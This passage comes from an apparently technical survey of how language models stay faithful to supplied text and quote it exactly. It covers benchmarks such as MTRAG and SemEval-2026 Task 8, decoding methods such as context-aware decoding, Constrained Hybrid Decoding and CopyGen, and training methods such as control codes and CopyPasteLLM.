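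FaithDial would nevertheless be poor training material for a decoder meant to quote. The workers were not allowed to copy segments of the text, because the researchers wanted replies in fresh wording, so the corrected replies share many single words with the text but few long runs of words. A copy-or-generate decoder trained on them would learn to reword the text faithfully but get little practice copying spans.

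FaithDial also shows that a trained checker can miss much of the unsupported content that people find. Dziri and colleagues trained a classifier, called a critic, on about 34,000 replies. The unfaithful examples came from the original data, and most of the faithful ones came from the edited data. The critic flagged 4.3% of the replies from the T5 model trained on FaithDial, while people found unsupported content in 23.2%. For the best model, the figures were 1.4% and 19.9%. The critic had probably learned partly to recognise the editors' style, which the models had also learned.

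### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The main recent tests of grounded conversation come from a group at IBM. For *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote 110 conversations with a live system, correcting its passages and answers as they went. This produced 842 test questions, each with the conversation before it. Rosenthal and colleagues followed in 2026 with MTRAG-UN, a benchmark with harder questions, and a public competition, SemEval-2026 Task 8, used the same format.

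All three use a claim-by-claim checker from RAGAS, an open-source evaluation kit, and adjust its score according to whether the system abstains when it should. Replying "I don't know" scores 1 if the passages don't contain the answer and 0 if they do. Answering an unanswerable question scores 0. The table gives results when the system received the correct passages.

| Test | System | Faithfulness |
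|---|---|---|
| MTRAG, 2025 | Human-corrected answers | 0.86 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.69 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.69 |
| MTRAG-UN, 2026 | Human-corrected answers | 0.85 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 |
| SemEval-2026, 507 questions | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.90 |
| | GLM-4.6 | 0.89 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.86 |
| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.84 |
| | Winning combination of seven models | 0.93 |

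The SemEval figures come from *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* by Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026), whose combination of models won the part of the competition that supplied passages. The 2025 scores are already out of date, and newer models than these are out and probably score higher.

The table does not show a steady improvement. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.62 on one test and 0.86 on another a few months later. The model had not changed, but the questions, the instructions to the model and the checker had. MTRAG-UN used GPT-OSS-120B as a judge, and it was also the top-scoring model. Human-corrected answers scored only about 0.86. In MTRAG, these answers dropped to 0.67 when the checker compared them with passages from a search engine instead of the ones the annotators had used.

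The winning system's score also makes it look better than it is. For each question, GPT-4o-mini picked the most faithful of seven candidate replies. The system scored 0.98 in the team's own tests, where GPT-4o-mini was also the checker, but 0.93 in the organisers' evaluation. Bondarenko and colleagues also point out a flaw in the test. All 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages, so a system that abstains whenever passages are missing, as theirs did, gets full marks on 19% of the test. In real use, a search nearly always returns something, so the system has to recognise when the passages are irrelevant.

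Faithfulness scores can be far lower when systems must find the passages themselves. Elchafei, Emam and colleagues (2026), in *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, report a score of 0.27 for their entry in that part of the competition.

Human ratings suggest smaller gaps. In MTRAG, three annotators rated replies to 159 questions on a scale of 1 to 4. On the questions with at least a partial answer, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both got 3.5 for faithfulness, against 3.8 for the human-corrected answers. For appropriateness, the models got 3.8 and 3.9, as good as the human-corrected answers. The models were weaker on faithfulness and completeness, which readers could easily miss. The checker's faithfulness score barely correlated (0.01) with which reply the annotators preferred.

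Multi-turn conversation remains difficult. In MTRAG, the search found 89% of the relevant passages for the first question in a conversation and 47% for later ones. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) revealed each of 750 factual questions one clue at a time, in 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models. Answers were 11.7% worse on average than when the model got the whole question at once. Sometimes the clues made poor search queries. In other cases, the system found the right passages over several turns but the model failed to combine them. Handa and Azad scored correctness, so their result does not show whether the wrong answers were also unfaithful.

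The competition also shows that a faithful reply can still be a poor one. Bondarenko and colleagues combined faithfulness with two comparisons against a reference answer. On this combined score, their system got 0.79 on answerable questions but only 0.37 on the 78 vague ones. GPT-4o-mini selected replies only for faithfulness, and it sometimes picked a confident answer from the passages over a question asking what the speaker meant.

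## Making quotations exact in current language models

The models that competed in SemEval-2026 have no pointers and no span mode. They generate quotations token by token from their whole vocabulary, like any other text. The quotations usually come out right because attention layers learn to copy during training. Interpretability researchers have found parts of these layers, called induction heads, that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and raise its score. If a contract contains "thirty days written notice" and the model has just written "thirty", an induction head raises the score of "days". This makes copying likely, but every other token in the vocabulary keeps some probability.

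### How often ordinary copying fails

Zhang, Gao and colleagues wrote the exact-copying test on which CopySpan did worse than a model with no copying component. It has four tasks. In the first, a model extracts clauses from contracts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and returns them in JSON, a structured data format. In another, it quotes a passage from a scientific article. In a third, it explains some Python code and then reproduces it, and in the last it copies an invented encryption key. An answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly, apart from blank lines and surrounding spaces.

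Three small open models averaged 51.85% on the whole test and 13.71% on contracts. The strongest model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got 99.20% of the keys and 97.38% of the code right, but only 56.03% of the contracts. GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both small models from 2025, scored 33.33% and 41.84% on contracts. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which would presumably do better.

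A model that can copy a long random key almost every time should also be able to copy a legal clause. DeepSeek's trouble with contracts more likely comes from identifying where a clause begins and ends, and from writing it as JSON, where line breaks and quotation marks must be escaped.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues describe two main kinds of error. In a drift, the model makes a mistake inside the quotation. One model copying a key wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but copied everything around it correctly. In an overrun, the model copies correctly but continues past the end of the intended passage. Models can also stop too soon. One model, asked for a full laboratory procedure, stopped after the first sentence and left out the sentence about control cells.

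### Raising the weight of the background text

One remedy is to adjust the model's scores in favour of the background text. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice at every step, with the text and without it. It then favours the tokens that the text made more likely:

new P(w) ∝ P_with(w) × (P_with(w) / P_without(w))^α

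The sign ∝ means that the program divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. Equivalently, the program can work with the scores before the softmax, taking (1 + α) times the score with the text minus α times the score without it. When α is 0, the model generates as usual, and larger values move its output further from what it would have generated without the text.

In their example, a document says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina has won, the 2023 LLaMA model still answered "Two", which was right when its training data was written. The probabilities below are invented. They use α = 1 and group all other words together.

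| Next word | With the text | Without the text | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.155 |
| Three | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.795 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The word "three" does not appear in the document, so no copying mechanism could have supplied it. Context-aware decoding can therefore help with inference and paraphrase as well as quotation, but it can also promote words that the document does not support. If the document raises an unsupported word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, that word's weight before the final division is 1.0, more than three times that of "Two".

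Shi and colleagues tested the method on an existing set of questions in which the original answer in each passage had been replaced with a random one. LLaMA with 30 billion parameters gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the adjustment. The gain is large, but the model still did not give the passage's answer in most cases. Current models do much better even without the adjustment, as Jeripity Venkata's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 showed.

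Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, add a bonus directly to the score of every token that occurs in the background text. They adapted the idea from watermarking, in which a program raises the scores of a chosen set of tokens so that software can later recognise the text as machine-written. There are three versions:

- The static version gives every token in the text the same bonus, δ. A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's weight by e², or about 7.4.
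- The context-aware version sets the bonus to δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) × D. D measures, from 0 to 1, how much the text changes the model's probabilities for the next token.
- The token-aware version multiplies that bonus by a relevance score for each token. The score is 60% attention and 40% similarity in meaning to the words of the text, scaled so that the average is 1.

The static bonus can stop a model from using a number that is not in the text, but it cannot help the model choose between two numbers that both appear there. In the pointer-generator example, where the decoder had to choose between a film's takings and the year 2005, both would get the same bonus. The token-aware version could give them different bonuses, but it relies partly on attention, which led the pointer-generator to the wrong entry.

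With Llama 3 8B, the token-aware version answered 73.4% of questions correctly when the text agreed with what the model had learned, compared with 66.8% for context-aware decoding. When passages were altered to contradict what the model had learned, the token-aware version got 32.4%, while AdaCAD, a context-aware decoder that adjusts its own strength, got 86.5%. Giving a bonus to the text's words doesn't remove the learned answer's advantage, whereas context-aware decoding targets that advantage directly by contrasting the model's predictions with and without the text.

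Three raters nevertheless rated the token-aware version more faithful than AdaCAD (4.31 against 4.03 out of 5) on a sample of news summaries and altered passages. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures unless the summaries account for the difference. The main tables compare the method only with other special decoders, so they don't show how much it improves on ordinary decoding.

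Giving tokens too large a bonus can ruin the text. When Zhang, Ye and colleagues removed the similarity part of the relevance score, so that it depended only on attention, the ROUGE-L of the summaries fell from 35.81 to 4.45. The way the bonus is scaled probably explains this. If one token out of 200 gets all the attention, it receives 200 times the average bonus, and the model can hardly write anything else.

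Work on these methods continues, for example in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026). Like the pointer-generator's soft switch, they all shift probabilities, so they can make a misquotation less likely but cannot rule it out.

### Removing every other token

Aircraft mechanics have to follow approved manuals exactly, so they need quotations that are certain to be right. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed Constrained Hybrid Decoding with this use in mind. Two of them work at Airbus Protect, a safety and security company.

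They took over the answer format of *SEMQA* (2023), which mixes free text with quotations from several sources and marks the quotations with square brackets. One of their reference answers reads "In the 1980s, radar was supplemented by [optronics]." A model that simply follows this format writes the words inside the brackets itself, so the brackets don't show that the words are really in the source. Constrained Hybrid Decoding controls what can go inside them:

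1. Before the reply begins, the program cuts the supplied passages into tokens and builds a suffix tree, an index that lets it find any run of tokens in them quickly.
2. The model writes freely until it produces "[", which switches the program to extraction mode.
3. At each step in this mode, the program looks up the tokens copied since the bracket and lists every token that follows that run somewhere in the passages.
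4. The program sets the score of every token that is not on the list to minus infinity, except for "]". The softmax then gives those tokens a probability of exactly 0.
5. The model picks from what is left. When it picks "]", it returns to writing freely, and it can open another quotation later.

The model also cannot end its reply inside a quotation. If the copied text reaches the end of a passage and there is nothing left to copy, the program closes the bracket itself.

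Suppose the passage is "the film made 279 million dollars in north america and 523 million dollars worldwide", with each word as one token. The other speaker has asked how much the film made worldwide, and the model has written "It made [". The table shows each step in generating a four-token quotation.

| Copied so far | Allowed next | Model's first choice without the mask | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
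| nothing | any word in the passage, or ] | about | 523 |
| 523 | million, or ] | million | million |
| 523 million | dollars, or ] | worldwide | dollars |
| 523 million dollars | worldwide, or ] | worldwide | worldwide |
| 523 million dollars worldwide | ] | ] | ] |

The mask changes the output in the first and third rows. In the third, suppose the model gives "worldwide" a probability of 0.50, "dollars" 0.30, "]" 0.10 and everything else 0.10. The mask allows only "dollars" and "]", and dividing their probabilities by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25. The model cannot skip a word, but it has a 0.25 probability of closing the quotation early, after "523 million".

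The allowed tokens depend on all the tokens copied so far in the quotation. If the quotation had begun with "million", the next token would have had to be "dollars". The token after that could have been either "in" or "worldwide", because "million dollars" occurs twice in the supplied text.

### What the mask achieved

To test the method, Signé and colleagues defined Extraction Faithfulness Accuracy, the share of quoted spans that appear word for word in the supplied passages. They used three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on medical, general and aeronautical questions. Each model answered the questions with the mask and then in the same bracketed format without it. The scores are averages over two runs.

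With the mask, between 98.1% and 100.0% of quotations were verbatim, depending on the model and dataset. Without it, the share fell as low as 37.1%, for Mistral Nemo on medical questions that call for long answers. In another test without the mask, a passage described a personality test as "open to anyone irrespective of experience", and Qwen3 quoted it as "anyone in the general public".

This table gives averages over four tests, with the figure for unmasked quotations first and the figure for masked quotations second.

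| Model | Verbatim quotations | Quotation identical to the reference | ROUGE-L | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.840 → 1.000 | 0.201 → 0.214 | 0.447 → 0.445 | 1.3 → 2.8 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.639 → 0.985 | 0.241 → 0.284 | 0.435 → 0.444 | 1.6 → 3.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.871 → 1.000 | 0.328 → 0.326 | 0.472 → 0.461 | 1.3 → 2.9 |

The mask did little harm to the overlap scores that Signé and colleagues use as a proxy for fluency. ROUGE-L never fell by more than 0.035 on any dataset, and on one set of medical questions it rose by 0.10 for Mistral Nemo. But these scores only measure similarity to reference answers. No one read the masked answers to judge whether they sound natural, which Signé and colleagues say would be a useful test.

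The delay is more noticeable. On the medical questions with long answers, whose passages average 831 tokens, answers took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds with the mask and 1.6 to 2.5 without it. Signé and colleagues attribute the delay to the number of quotations, but it also seems to grow with the amount of text. The mask added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds when the text was one short passage about aeronautics, but when four irrelevant passages were added, masked answers took over 4 seconds instead of less than 1.

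Much of this delay may come from the implementation. In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) use a similar mask to make a model reproduce an entire input while marking parts of it. Their models wrote 19.5 tokens per second with the mask and 19.4 without it.

The failed quotations in Constrained Hybrid Decoding seem to result from how models split text into tokens. Some vocabularies have a single token for "[S". When the model produces that token instead of a plain "[", the program doesn't detect that a quotation has begun and never applies the mask. Square brackets in the source, which are common in legal quotations, cause a related problem because copying a closing bracket would switch the program back to free writing too soon.

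Štulc and Drchal avoid the token problem by comparing bytes, the units computers use to store characters, so a marked part can begin or end in the middle of a token. They also add a rule for source characters that look like the start of a mark. Without their mask, models altered the text they were meant to reproduce in 34.6% of outputs. With it, 56 of 255,312 outputs (0.022%) failed, all because the model ran out of space or never finished its preliminary reasoning.

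### Choosing where a copy ends

The mask in Constrained Hybrid Decoding prevents drift but not overruns, because a token past the right ending is still in the text. Zhang, Gao and colleagues designed CopyGen to reduce both. It leaves the language model unchanged and adds three small networks that determine when to copy, how far to copy, and how much of the proposed copy to keep.

CopyGen first finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the reply so far that also occurs in the source. If the run is shorter than five tokens, the model writes normally, since a shared word or two could be a coincidence. Otherwise, one of the small networks decides whether to copy, using the length of the run and the model's internal state.

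If the decision is to copy, another network predicts how many tokens to take. For quotations from scientific articles, the median proposal for Qwen3-8B was 197 tokens, and the median length kept was 140. Long proposals do little harm because the last stage can shorten them.

In that stage, the program feeds the proposed tokens to the language model and calculates a source margin at each position:

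margin = score of the source token − highest score of any other token

A positive margin means the model would have written this token anyway. Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that correctly copied tokens mostly have large positive margins, while margins at errors cluster around zero. The right token's margin is slightly negative in a drift, and the next source token's margin is slightly positive in an overrun, so no single cut-off can fix both errors.

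The third network therefore computes a correction between −8 and 8 for each position from the margin and the model's internal state. CopyGen keeps the proposed tokens that come before the first one whose corrected margin is zero or below. For example, if the raw margins for four proposed tokens are 6.2, −0.3, 4.1 and 0.4, and the corrections are 0, 1.1, 0.1 and −0.9, the corrected margins are 6.2, 0.8, 4.2 and −0.5. The program then outputs the first three tokens and drops the last. Without the corrections, it would have stopped after one. When it keeps no tokens, the program writes a single token, applying the same correction to tokens that could continue the source.

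Training raises the margin for tokens inside the correct passage and lowers it for the token just after it. Positions with margins near zero matter most, because the others are already unlikely to produce errors.

This table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro for comparison. Fine-tuning means training the language model itself further on examples of the task.

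| Task | Ordinary | CopyGen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with CopyGen | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7 | 23.6 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 56.0 |
| Scientific articles | 62.3 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 77.2 |
| Code | 76.9 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 97.4 |
| Random keys | 54.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 95.7 | 99.2 |
| Average | 51.9 | 70.3 | 91.3 | 95.2 | 82.5 |

CopyGen raised the average from 51.9% to 70.3% without any change to the language models. Fine-tuning alone raised it to 91.3%, with the biggest difference on contracts. This suggests that the models struggled with contracts mainly because they didn't know what the task required, such as which clause to quote and in what format, and less because they couldn't copy exactly. After fine-tuning, CopyGen added almost nothing except on random keys, where meaning doesn't help and every character has to be right.

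How well CopyGen works also depends on the kind of document it was trained on. Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained a version for Qwen3-8B on only scientific articles and code, then tested it on contracts. It scored 16.31%, the same as the model without CopyGen, while a version trained on contracts scored 34.75%. A version trained on contracts may therefore not work on repair manuals.

CopyGen also made the models about 15 times faster on average, from 59.3 to 901.0 tokens per second, because it can output a long stretch of source in one step. Random keys raised this average a lot, since CopyGen copied them at 2,677 tokens per second. On code, the speed rose only from 58 to 91. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, CopyGen made Qwen3-8B about 3 times faster on the three realistic tasks.

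### Which parts of CopyGen matter

Zhang, Gao and colleagues removed CopyGen's parts one at a time. Without the correction, exact match fell to 44.9%, 60.5% and 50.0% for the three models, within half a point of ordinary decoding. The correction therefore makes CopyGen more accurate, and the other parts mostly make it faster. When they replaced the predicted length with a fixed one, accuracy fell by no more than about three points, but speed dropped by more than half.

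A simpler correction, adding 1 to every margin, raised Qwen3-8B's average on the three realistic tasks from 58.0% to only 59.5%, while the learned correction raised it to 72.9%. The uniform addition corrects some drifting tokens but also encourages overruns.

Other methods did no better. Two programs ran faster than ordinary decoding but scored exactly the same, as expected, because they propose copies from the source and keep only what the model would have written anyway. A rule that always follows the longest match in the source scored 26.3%.

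A simple mask that limited the model to tokens that continue a run in the source scored 51.6%, slightly below ordinary decoding. It got none of the contracts right, because the model has to write JSON around the clauses. It improved code from 76.9% to 89.4% but left random keys at 54.5%. The mask should have prevented swaps like "Ipv" for "IPv", and the paper does not explain why it didn't help with the keys. Averaged over the three models, CopySpan beat ordinary decoding only on code, where it scored 85.0%.

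Constrained Hybrid Decoding prevents altered words inside the brackets, but the model still chooses which passage to copy and where to stop. CopyGen improves the stopping point and reduces altered words, but it guarantees neither a correct ending nor an exact copy. One could put CopyGen's learned stopping point inside a mask, though Zhang, Gao and colleagues did not test this.

### What a marked quotation guarantees

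Constrained Hybrid Decoding guarantees only that, if the program recognises the opening bracket, the words up to the closing bracket appear as an unbroken run in at least one of the supplied passages. It does not require the model to quote, nor does it ensure that a quotation answers the question or that the words around it are true.

For the earlier passage about the film's takings, the reply "It made [279 million dollars] worldwide" would score a perfect 1.000 for Extraction Faithfulness Accuracy, since the bracketed words are in the passage. But the reply would be false, because that sum covers only North America and the model added "worldwide" itself. The truth of RefNet's box-office reply also depended on words outside the copied span.

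NEST, a system that copies for other reasons, shows how little a verbatim score can mean on its own. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, designed it to improve answers, to show where their words come from and to write faster. It compares internal states, as CoCoLex does, to raise the probability of copying. When the match is good enough, NEST proposes the source's next few tokens as well. It keeps each one with a probability of:

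min(1, P(token) / (γ × P(likeliest token)))

When NEST rejects a token proposed from the source, it drops the rest of the proposal. Li and colleagues set the acceptance threshold γ to 0.05, so NEST always keeps a source token that is at least a twentieth as likely as the model's first choice. With this setting, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters ran 1.8 times faster. Between 33.2% and 95.5% of the tokens in NEST's answers came from the source, depending on the model and task.

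When Signé and colleagues ran NEST on Qwen3, 99.0% of its copied spans were verbatim, but only 5.3% were identical to the reference quotation. In one example, the passage said that 117 planes had been allowed to fly although they broke US safety rules. NEST answered that there were 11, and marked the second "1" as copied from the source. Its other copied spans included "to" and "operated commercially". Even a single common word gets full credit for being verbatim, so a system that copies many scraps can score highly.

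The 5.3% understates how well NEST did, because it was not designed to quote complete answers. The right answer appeared somewhere in its copied words about as often as in those of Constrained Hybrid Decoding (0.487 against 0.506 on Qwen3). All of Constrained Hybrid Decoding's quotations on Qwen3 were verbatim, but only 32.6% were identical to the reference, almost the same as the 32.8% when the model wrote its own quotations. The true share of good quotations is higher, because some of the medical reference answers are full sentences in new words, which no quotation could match. Even so, the mask evidently did not help this model choose what to quote.

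Štulc and Drchal report the same limit. When their models marked the answer to a legal question in a passage, the marked text averaged 138 characters, compared with 63 in the reference. They warn that users who mistake a guarantee of verbatim text for a guarantee of correctness would trust wrong answers.

A model can also quote from a text that doesn't answer the question. About a quarter of the aeronautical questions had no answer in the passages, and Signé and colleagues told the models to reply "No answer" to those. The precision and recall they report imply that, with irrelevant passages added, models using the mask still answered about half to four fifths of the unanswerable questions. Models without the mask did about as badly, so the mask did not cause the problem, but a real quotation could make such an answer more convincing.

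A simpler way to catch invented quotations is to have a program search the source for each quotation after the model has finished and reject those it doesn't find. Unlike a mask, this works with commercial models that don't let customers change the scores at each step. With a mask, the model never has to start again, but the mask also hides a warning sign. If the source contains nothing like what the model was about to quote, an unmasked model writes an invented quotation, which a search would detect, while a masked model has to quote something real or close the bracket.

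### A grammar for each turn

Signé and colleagues and Zhang, Gao and colleagues both tested their systems on single requests with no prior conversation. In conversation, a vague question such as "what about the other one?" makes it harder to choose a passage, and neither system addresses that choice. The nearest precedent is the calendar assistant in *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth* (Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), which constrains every word of the reply, including the words between the facts.

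In Fang and colleagues' system, a separate component turns the user's request into a small program, such as one that finds the events on a given date. They wrote 187 rules that describe such programs and their results in words. One rule produces sentences like "I found one event on Monday", in which the number and the date must come from the result. For each turn, the system applies the rules to the current program to build a grammar that defines all the allowed replies. A language model chooses a reply word by word, and at each step the system discards any partial reply that cannot be completed into an allowed one.

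The grammar is responsible for truthfulness and the language model for fluency. When Fang and colleagues picked replies at random from the grammar, raters judged 92.3% of them truthful but only 62.3% grammatical. The table gives the ratings for 297 replies.

| Replies | Grammatical | Relevant | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without the grammar | 98.7% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| Language model with the grammar | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
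| Reference replies | 99.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% |

The reference replies fell short of 100% because of data errors, rater mistakes and tied votes, so the grammar probably removed nearly all false statements. The unconstrained model was given the correct search results but still made errors, such as listing a 4:00 to 4:30 meeting as 5:00 to 5:30.

Truthful replies were not always helpful. One user asked the assistant to find any events from the previous March. The reference reply named an event with its date and time, while the constrained system replied "Looks like it." The grammar allowed both, and the language model gave the short one a higher probability.

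This protection depends on the form of the data. A calendar stores each event's name, date and time separately, so a rule can tie the words "on Monday" to the right date. A film review or repair manual has no separate fields, and writing rules for everything a manual might say would be far more work. For ordinary prose, a mask can protect the quotation but not the sentence around it. How readily the model quotes depends on its training, and some researchers have tried preference training for copying.

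## Training models to copy, and what the reward teaches

Masks and pointers control copying while a model writes, whereas training can change how likely the model is to copy. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues tried this for grounded conversation in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021), using control codes, which are extra tokens at the start of the input that describe the kind of reply that should follow.

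They worked with Wizard of Wikipedia, whose human replies often leave the text behind. Of its 73,571 training replies, 44% were in the first person, and an entailment classifier found that only 23% followed from the passage the speaker had picked. Rashkin and colleagues kept all of them and labelled each one with three codes:

- **Objective voice:** whether the reply avoids words such as "I" and "my".
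- **Word overlap:** the share of the reply's words that occur in the passage, sorted into a high, a middle and a low third.
- **Entailment:** whether the classifier finds that the passage entails the reply.

During training, a program computes the codes from the human's reply and puts them before the passage and the conversation. The model learns to associate some codes with chatty replies and others with close restatements. After training, there is no human reply to measure, so the program always supplies the codes for no first person, high overlap and entailed. The model can still learn conversational English from a reply such as "I absolutely love to surf", but it associates that reply with codes that the program never supplies in use. Similar codes steered CTRL, the model that kept closest to its source in Dziri and colleagues' audit.

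Adding the codes raised the share of replies from Google's T5 that the classifier judged entailed from 45.1% to 89.0%. The classifier had also set the codes, so the human ratings are better evidence. Three people rated 100 replies from each version on a scale of 1 to 5. Two versions also resampled, drawing up to ten replies and stopping at the first that passed all three tests.

| T5 version | Fluent | Relevant | Faithful | Objective |
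|---|---|---|---|---|
| No codes | 5.00 | 4.84 | 3.66 | 2.82 |
| Resampling only | 4.99 | 4.77 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Codes only | 5.00 | 4.66 | 4.64 | 4.53 |
| Codes and resampling | 5.00 | 4.82 | 4.42 | 4.30 |

Faithfulness rose by a full point with the codes alone, and relevance fell by about a fifth of a point. For example, in one chat a speaker asked when a chemist made Chanel's first perfume. Without codes, T5 answered "he was making it in the 1920s". With them, it returned the whole passage, a sentence about Chanel wanting a scent to "epitomize the flapper", which gives no date for the perfume.

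A reply that copied from the passage could also be wrong. Asked whether the boxer George Foreman invented the grill that bears his name, GPT-2 with codes replied "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". According to the passage, Boehm created the grill, so the right answer was no. The error was in "yes, he did it", which the model added before the words it copied.

Asking only for supported replies taught T5 to copy. When each code was tested separately, the entailment code raised the model's word overlap to 77.7%, slightly higher than the 76.1% reached with the overlap code.

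T5 also did about as well on the automatic measures when Rashkin and colleagues dropped the codes and trained it on only the 12,000 or so replies that passed all three tests. As with FaithDial, most of the improvement came from the choice of training replies. These models are tiny by current standards, but researchers still score replies for closeness to a source and train on the scores.

### Copy coverage and copy density

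More recent methods use preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes a method that draws several answers from a model, ranks them by how much they quote from a trusted collection such as Wikipedia, and trains the model to favour the ones that quote more. That model quotes from memory. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied preference training to copying from a supplied text, producing models they call CopyPasteLLM.

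They measure copying with two numbers. A program goes through the answer from the first word, finds the longest run starting there that also occurs in the text, records it as a fragment and jumps past it. If the word doesn't occur in the text at all, the program moves on by one. Then:

copy coverage = (sum of the fragment lengths) / (length of the answer)

copy density = (sum of the squared fragment lengths) / (length of the answer)

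Coverage is the fraction of the answer that the fragments account for. Density squares the length of each fragment, which gives long fragments more weight, so one run of six words counts for 36 while six single words count for 6.

For example, a model might be given the passage from the previous section, "the film made 279 million dollars in north america and 523 million dollars worldwide", and asked how much the film made worldwide.

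| Reply | Fragment lengths | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| it made 523 million dollars worldwide | 1, 4 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 17/6 = 2.83 |
| takings came to 523 million dollars across the globe | 3, 1 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 10/9 = 1.11 |
| the film made 279 million dollars worldwide | 6, 1 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 37/7 = 5.29 |

The third reply scores highest on both measures and is the only false one. Coverage also counts single words, including "the", so an answer can reach 0.4 or 0.5 without quoting anything.

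### Three ways to write a copied answer

To get training examples, Long and colleagues prompted existing models to copy heavily, in three ways:

- **CP-Order** has the model extract every relevant sentence exactly as it stands, then put the sentences in the best order. The model adds nothing.
- **CP-Link** does the same, then lets the model write transitions of up to 15 words between the sentences.
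- **CP-Refine** uses two roles. A writer drafts an answer, a reviewer comments on copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency, and the writer revises, for up to five rounds. The loop ends early if a score that combines coverage and density reaches 0.99, and by the published formula that requires a coverage of at least 0.98.

The table compares them with a plain instruction to stick strictly to the text. Scores are averaged over three sets of questions. Faithfulness is the average of two automatic checkers. Perplexity, computed with GPT-2, is a proxy for fluency, and lower is better.

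| Method | Faithfulness, Mistral 7B | Perplexity, Mistral 7B | Faithfulness, DeepSeek-V3 | Perplexity, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 77.6 | 26.8 | 71.9 | 42.6 |
| CP-Order | 87.7 | 47.3 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| CP-Link | 89.3 | 52.8 | 80.5 | 32.8 |
| CP-Refine | 87.3 | 21.0 | 88.9 | 26.1 |

Strict reordering made Mistral's answers much less fluent, because sentences from different parts of a document don't follow on from each other. CP-Refine's answers were nearly as faithful and read better on both models. The fluency figures are somewhat suspect, though. Plain answers from Llama 3.1 8B had an average perplexity of 134.8, which surely reflects a quirk of the measure rather than unreadable prose, and no human readers evaluated the answers.

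The transitions added few words, but they cut faithfulness by more than ten points on DeepSeek-V3. Long and colleagues also had a language model compare answers in pairs and pick the one with fewer false links between unrelated facts. CP-Link came last of the five methods on all three sets of questions. A connecting phrase such as "as a result" adds a claim that the extracted sentences on either side may not support.

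### Turning answers into preferences

Long and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 answer each of 365 questions, supplied with its text, in six ways, three that copied from the text and three ordinary. They filtered out answers that scored badly on faithfulness, copying, relevance or fluency. A language model then judged the rest in pairs, and the researchers used the results to rank the answers by Elo rating, the system used in chess.

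The dataset had a correct answer for 349 of the 365 questions. For these, the program appended the correct answer to the best copying response and wrong answers to the others, a step Long and colleagues call stamping. Each question gave about five pairs, or roughly 1,800 in all.

The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the loss is:

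−log σ(β × [log(P(A) / P₀(A)) − log(P(B) / P₀(B))])

P is the model's current probability for the answer, P₀ is the frozen copy's, and β was 0.3. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the bracket is 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.51. The loss depends only on how far the probabilities have moved from the frozen copy's, so it doesn't matter that long answers are always improbable.

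### What the accuracy gain measures

The main test was FaithEval, a set of science questions with passages altered to say something false, where the right answer is the one the passage gives. After training, Llama 3 8B chose that answer 92.8% of the time. The best competing method, Context-DPO, reached 80.2% after training on 18,000 examples, about fifty times as many as this method used. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 89.3% with this method and 77.1% with Context-DPO.

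These gains are large, but they don't measure copying in replies, because the test was multiple choice and the prompt told the model to output a single letter with no explanation. When the models wrote out their reasoning instead, the expected answer appeared in it 37.2% of the time for CopyPasteLLM and 36.7% for Context-DPO, practically the same. Long and colleagues attribute the low figures to FaithEval's long reference answers, which are hard to match exactly.

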